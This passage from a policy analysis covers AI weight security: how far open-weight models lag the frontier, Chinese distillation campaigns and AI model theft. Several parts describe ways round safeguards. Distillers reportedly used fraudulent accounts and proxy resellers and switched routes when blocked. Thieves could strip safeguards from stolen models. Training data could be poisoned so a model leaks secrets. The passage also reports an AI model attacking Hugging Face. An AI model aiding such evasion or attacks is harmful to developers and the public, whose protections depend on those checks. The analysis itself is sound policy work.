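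If American and Chinese suppliers set different security terms, countries that host their models may choose the less demanding supplier, and each supplier will have a reason to relax its terms. Washington and Beijing could prevent this by requiring the same minimum, perhaps SL3, from every foreign data centre that receives their companies' unpublished frontier models. Inspectors from either country, or from a neutral one, could then visit sites in Malaysia or Brazil without entering an American or Chinese laboratory, so neither government would have to trust the other with its secrets. Such an agreement wouldn't protect the models that the two governments most want to steal from each other.

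## How much does guarding weights slow the spread of capabilities?

Even perfect security around a model would not keep its abilities exclusive for long. Other companies can train on the model's answers, publish the weights of an equally good model, hire people who know the methods, or work the methods out for themselves. Sceptics therefore argue that guarding weights delays the spread of capabilities only until the fastest of these routes succeeds.

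The logic is sound, so what matters is how much time that is. In an invented example, a company releases a guarded model today, and an open-weight model will match it in eight months. Preventing a theft on the first day buys eight months. If the thief would have needed two months, it buys six:

Time bought = time until the fastest other route succeeds − time the theft would take

If a competitor could copy the dangerous abilities through distillation in five months, the gain would shrink to three.

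Suppose the guarded model is unreleased and two generations ahead of anything on sale, and a new generation arrives every six months. Outsiders can't distil the model because they can't access it, and open-weight models need 12 months longer to match it than to match the best model on sale. Preventing a theft today then delays the spread of its capabilities by up to 20 months.

These gains also repeat with each new model. A spy with lasting access could steal every one and never fall behind. Defences that kept the spy out would maintain an eight-month lag for as long as they held.

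### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score on a general index and a company publishing the weights of a model with an equal score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, but Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so only closed models had performed at that level for just 64 days. The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long guarding Fable 5.1's weights could have delayed the spread of its capabilities.

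Other tests give longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills separately and found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6–10 months through most of 2025, though the gap has since narrowed (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, one of the longest recent lags (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists both general and cyber results.

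| Who measured | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months |
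| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6–7 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend partly on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

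Companies that trail the leaders also have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. A security standard for American companies does not change that incentive.

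### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series, and that academics commonly distil major companies' models. Just Security distinguishes the Chinese campaigns from these uses by their fraudulent accounts and attempts to evade the developers' defences.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly reached the models through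 resellers and proxy services that hid their identities, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched routes when a developer blocked them.

Distillation costs far less than training. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, against roughly $140 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Distillation can also be hard to spot. Anthropic had earlier accused three of the six companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, according to Fox News. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed.

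The agencies' account has at least one mistake. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI. The agencies may have had a longer period in mind.

Moonshot is accused of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the shutdown in June, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot unveiled K3. If the accusation is right, distillation can work within weeks, at least for the last stages of training. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses that the model was about six months behind overall, but less far behind in its later training than in its main training run. Distillation would produce that pattern, since a company still needs a strong model of its own to train on the other model's answers.

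China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a similar White House charge in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with cloud companies and each other, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers would give some honest customers worse ones without telling them. Martindale adds that distillers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop because the original users did nothing unusual.

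How much these defences would widen the lag depends on why Chinese models are good. The agencies mainly credit distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms, an advantage that blocking fake accounts would not remove. Both causes probably matter, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

### A distilled copy and a stolen one

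Defenders of weight security reply that distillation produces only an imitation of the model a thief would get. In April the White House said only that distilled models "appear to match" American ones, in the words of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Tests of Kimi K3 provide some evidence for this reply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the best American models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. One test used 41 real flaws in the software Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

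The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a company collecting Claude's public answers gets few examples of its most dangerous skills because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If this is right, the safeguards on a public service also protect against distillation, especially in the areas that matter most for nonproliferation.

Timing is another possible explanation. The best American models had made an unusually large jump in hacking skill in April, so any model a few months behind would have fallen well short in July, however its developer had trained it. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet its model GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general skills. CAISI found its general skills similar to those of a model from December 2025 and its hacking skills similar to those of one from February 2026.

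Stealing a model does not carry this uncertainty. A criminal group that stole one of the leading American models last summer and removed its safeguards could have expected about 20 successes out of 41. The same group using K3 could have expected none, even though K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks.

That advantage may not have lasted long. By late October, researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. This task was easier, because a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but the resulting attacks were usable.

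Thieves can also take models that nobody outside the company can use. Each lag in the table starts at the closed model's release, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Only theft or leaked methods would have given outsiders a head start on matching the unreleased model in Anthropic's August risk report.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

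RAND's separate levels for research methods, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to protect what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether applied in the main training run, in later training, or when running the finished model. A company has to secure its weights to a suitable level before adding protections for these insights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

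The main difficulty in guarding training methods is that they can be described in very little data. A thief would need a year to send heavily compressed weights over the 5-kilobit-per-second link, but could send a 500-word description of a new training method in about five seconds. The experts in the study observed that someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a conversation at a party.

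Ideas also exist in several places at once. A training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack vectors to the earlier list. Five involve watching or listening to people, or learning from former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives away secrets.

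The main way to protect research knowledge is to divide it so that few people have all of it. At ISL3 a company classifies its information and separates its networks. At ISL4 and ISL5 it may need shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. These rules would probably disrupt research more than weight security does, since a company can lock up a file without stopping its staff from discussing their work.

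The value of a stolen training method depends on who steals it. Stolen weights work immediately, but a training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and skilled engineers. A terrorist group could do little with it, while a rival developer could use it in every later model. Some methods for improving finished models are an exception because they need few resources, so a small team could apply them to an open-weight model.

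The study's growth figures allow a rough estimate for a rival. The halving of computing needs every eight months through better methods amounts to about a threefold gain a year, and developers have also increased the computing power they use about fivefold a year. Together, these make a fifteenfold yearly gain. A rival that stole a whole year's improvements in method, and had none of them already, would gain

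ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months

The head start a company gets from secret methods is comparable to the lag of open-weight models, so a company that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose most of its lead over a well-equipped rival if its methods leaked. The loss would be smaller if the rival was about to discover the same methods. Ideas can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

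### How many months does security buy?

A reasonable estimate is that guarding a released model's weights delays the spread of general skills by two to six months and of hacking skills by four to seven. The delay could be longer for skills that safeguards keep out of public answers, though nobody has measured this. For an unreleased model, the delay also includes the time until its release. None of these estimates applies to biological weapons, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking tests.

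These are upper limits, and security only changes the odds of a theft. If better protection cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and each prevented theft delays the spread of capabilities by six months, the average delay is 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 months. That average reflects a full six-month delay in one case out of five and no delay in the others.

The delay from preventing a theft also depends on who the thief is. China's government can turn to Chinese developers, whose unpublished models may be closer to the frontier than their open ones, so preventing a Chinese theft may delay China by fewer months than the table suggests. A terrorist group usually has to wait for an open release. If a thief would publish the weights, preventing the theft delays everyone else's access too.

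Uren argues in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute about restricting closed models no longer matters because open-weight models have advanced. He reads a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer limit the models' capabilities to well-meaning users.

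But the agencies were calling for preparation, which takes time. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. If, for example, administrators install an important fix on a fifth of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, 41% of the machines are still exposed after four months and 17% after eight. In this example, doubling the window from four months to eight cuts the number of exposed machines by more than half.

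The benefit of delay depends on defenders using the time. Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A delay of a few months also helps less against biological threats if defences such as new vaccines take years to develop and distribute.

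### Does guarding models concentrate power?

Supporters of open weights object to the goal of slowing the spread of capabilities. An organisation that downloads a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to its own work, and rely on it not to change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Researchers also need weights for some safety work. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it.

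Their deeper worry is that if a few companies hold all the strongest models, those companies and their governments will decide who may use them and on what terms. Mozilla compares this to one company's attempt to control access to the early web. After the June order against Anthropic, for example, customers around the world lost access to two models within hours, while a business running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its access.

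Some people doubt that open weights are the remedy. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models and would lose business in such a world.

Security against theft and limits on publication are separate policies. A standard such as SL3 stops people from taking a model without permission but leaves its owner free to publish it. Theft is also a poor way to share power, because an intelligence service that steals a model will probably keep it secret, which adds one more powerful holder and gives the public no access.

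This answer works less well for models that never leave the company. Strict security reduces the number of people who can see what such a model does, and a developer or government could use the model to gain an advantage without outsiders knowing. Weaker security would mostly help spies, so the remedy has to be outside oversight, such as resident examiners and published incident reports. A government that required SL5 without such oversight would make this problem worse.

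*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer releases more of a model as it shows that the risks are manageable. This would keep most models open and hold back the few that could cause great harm. But *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Until the main AI powers agree on a common test for release, a developer could spend heavily on guarding a model and then see a competitor publish an equally capable one two months later.
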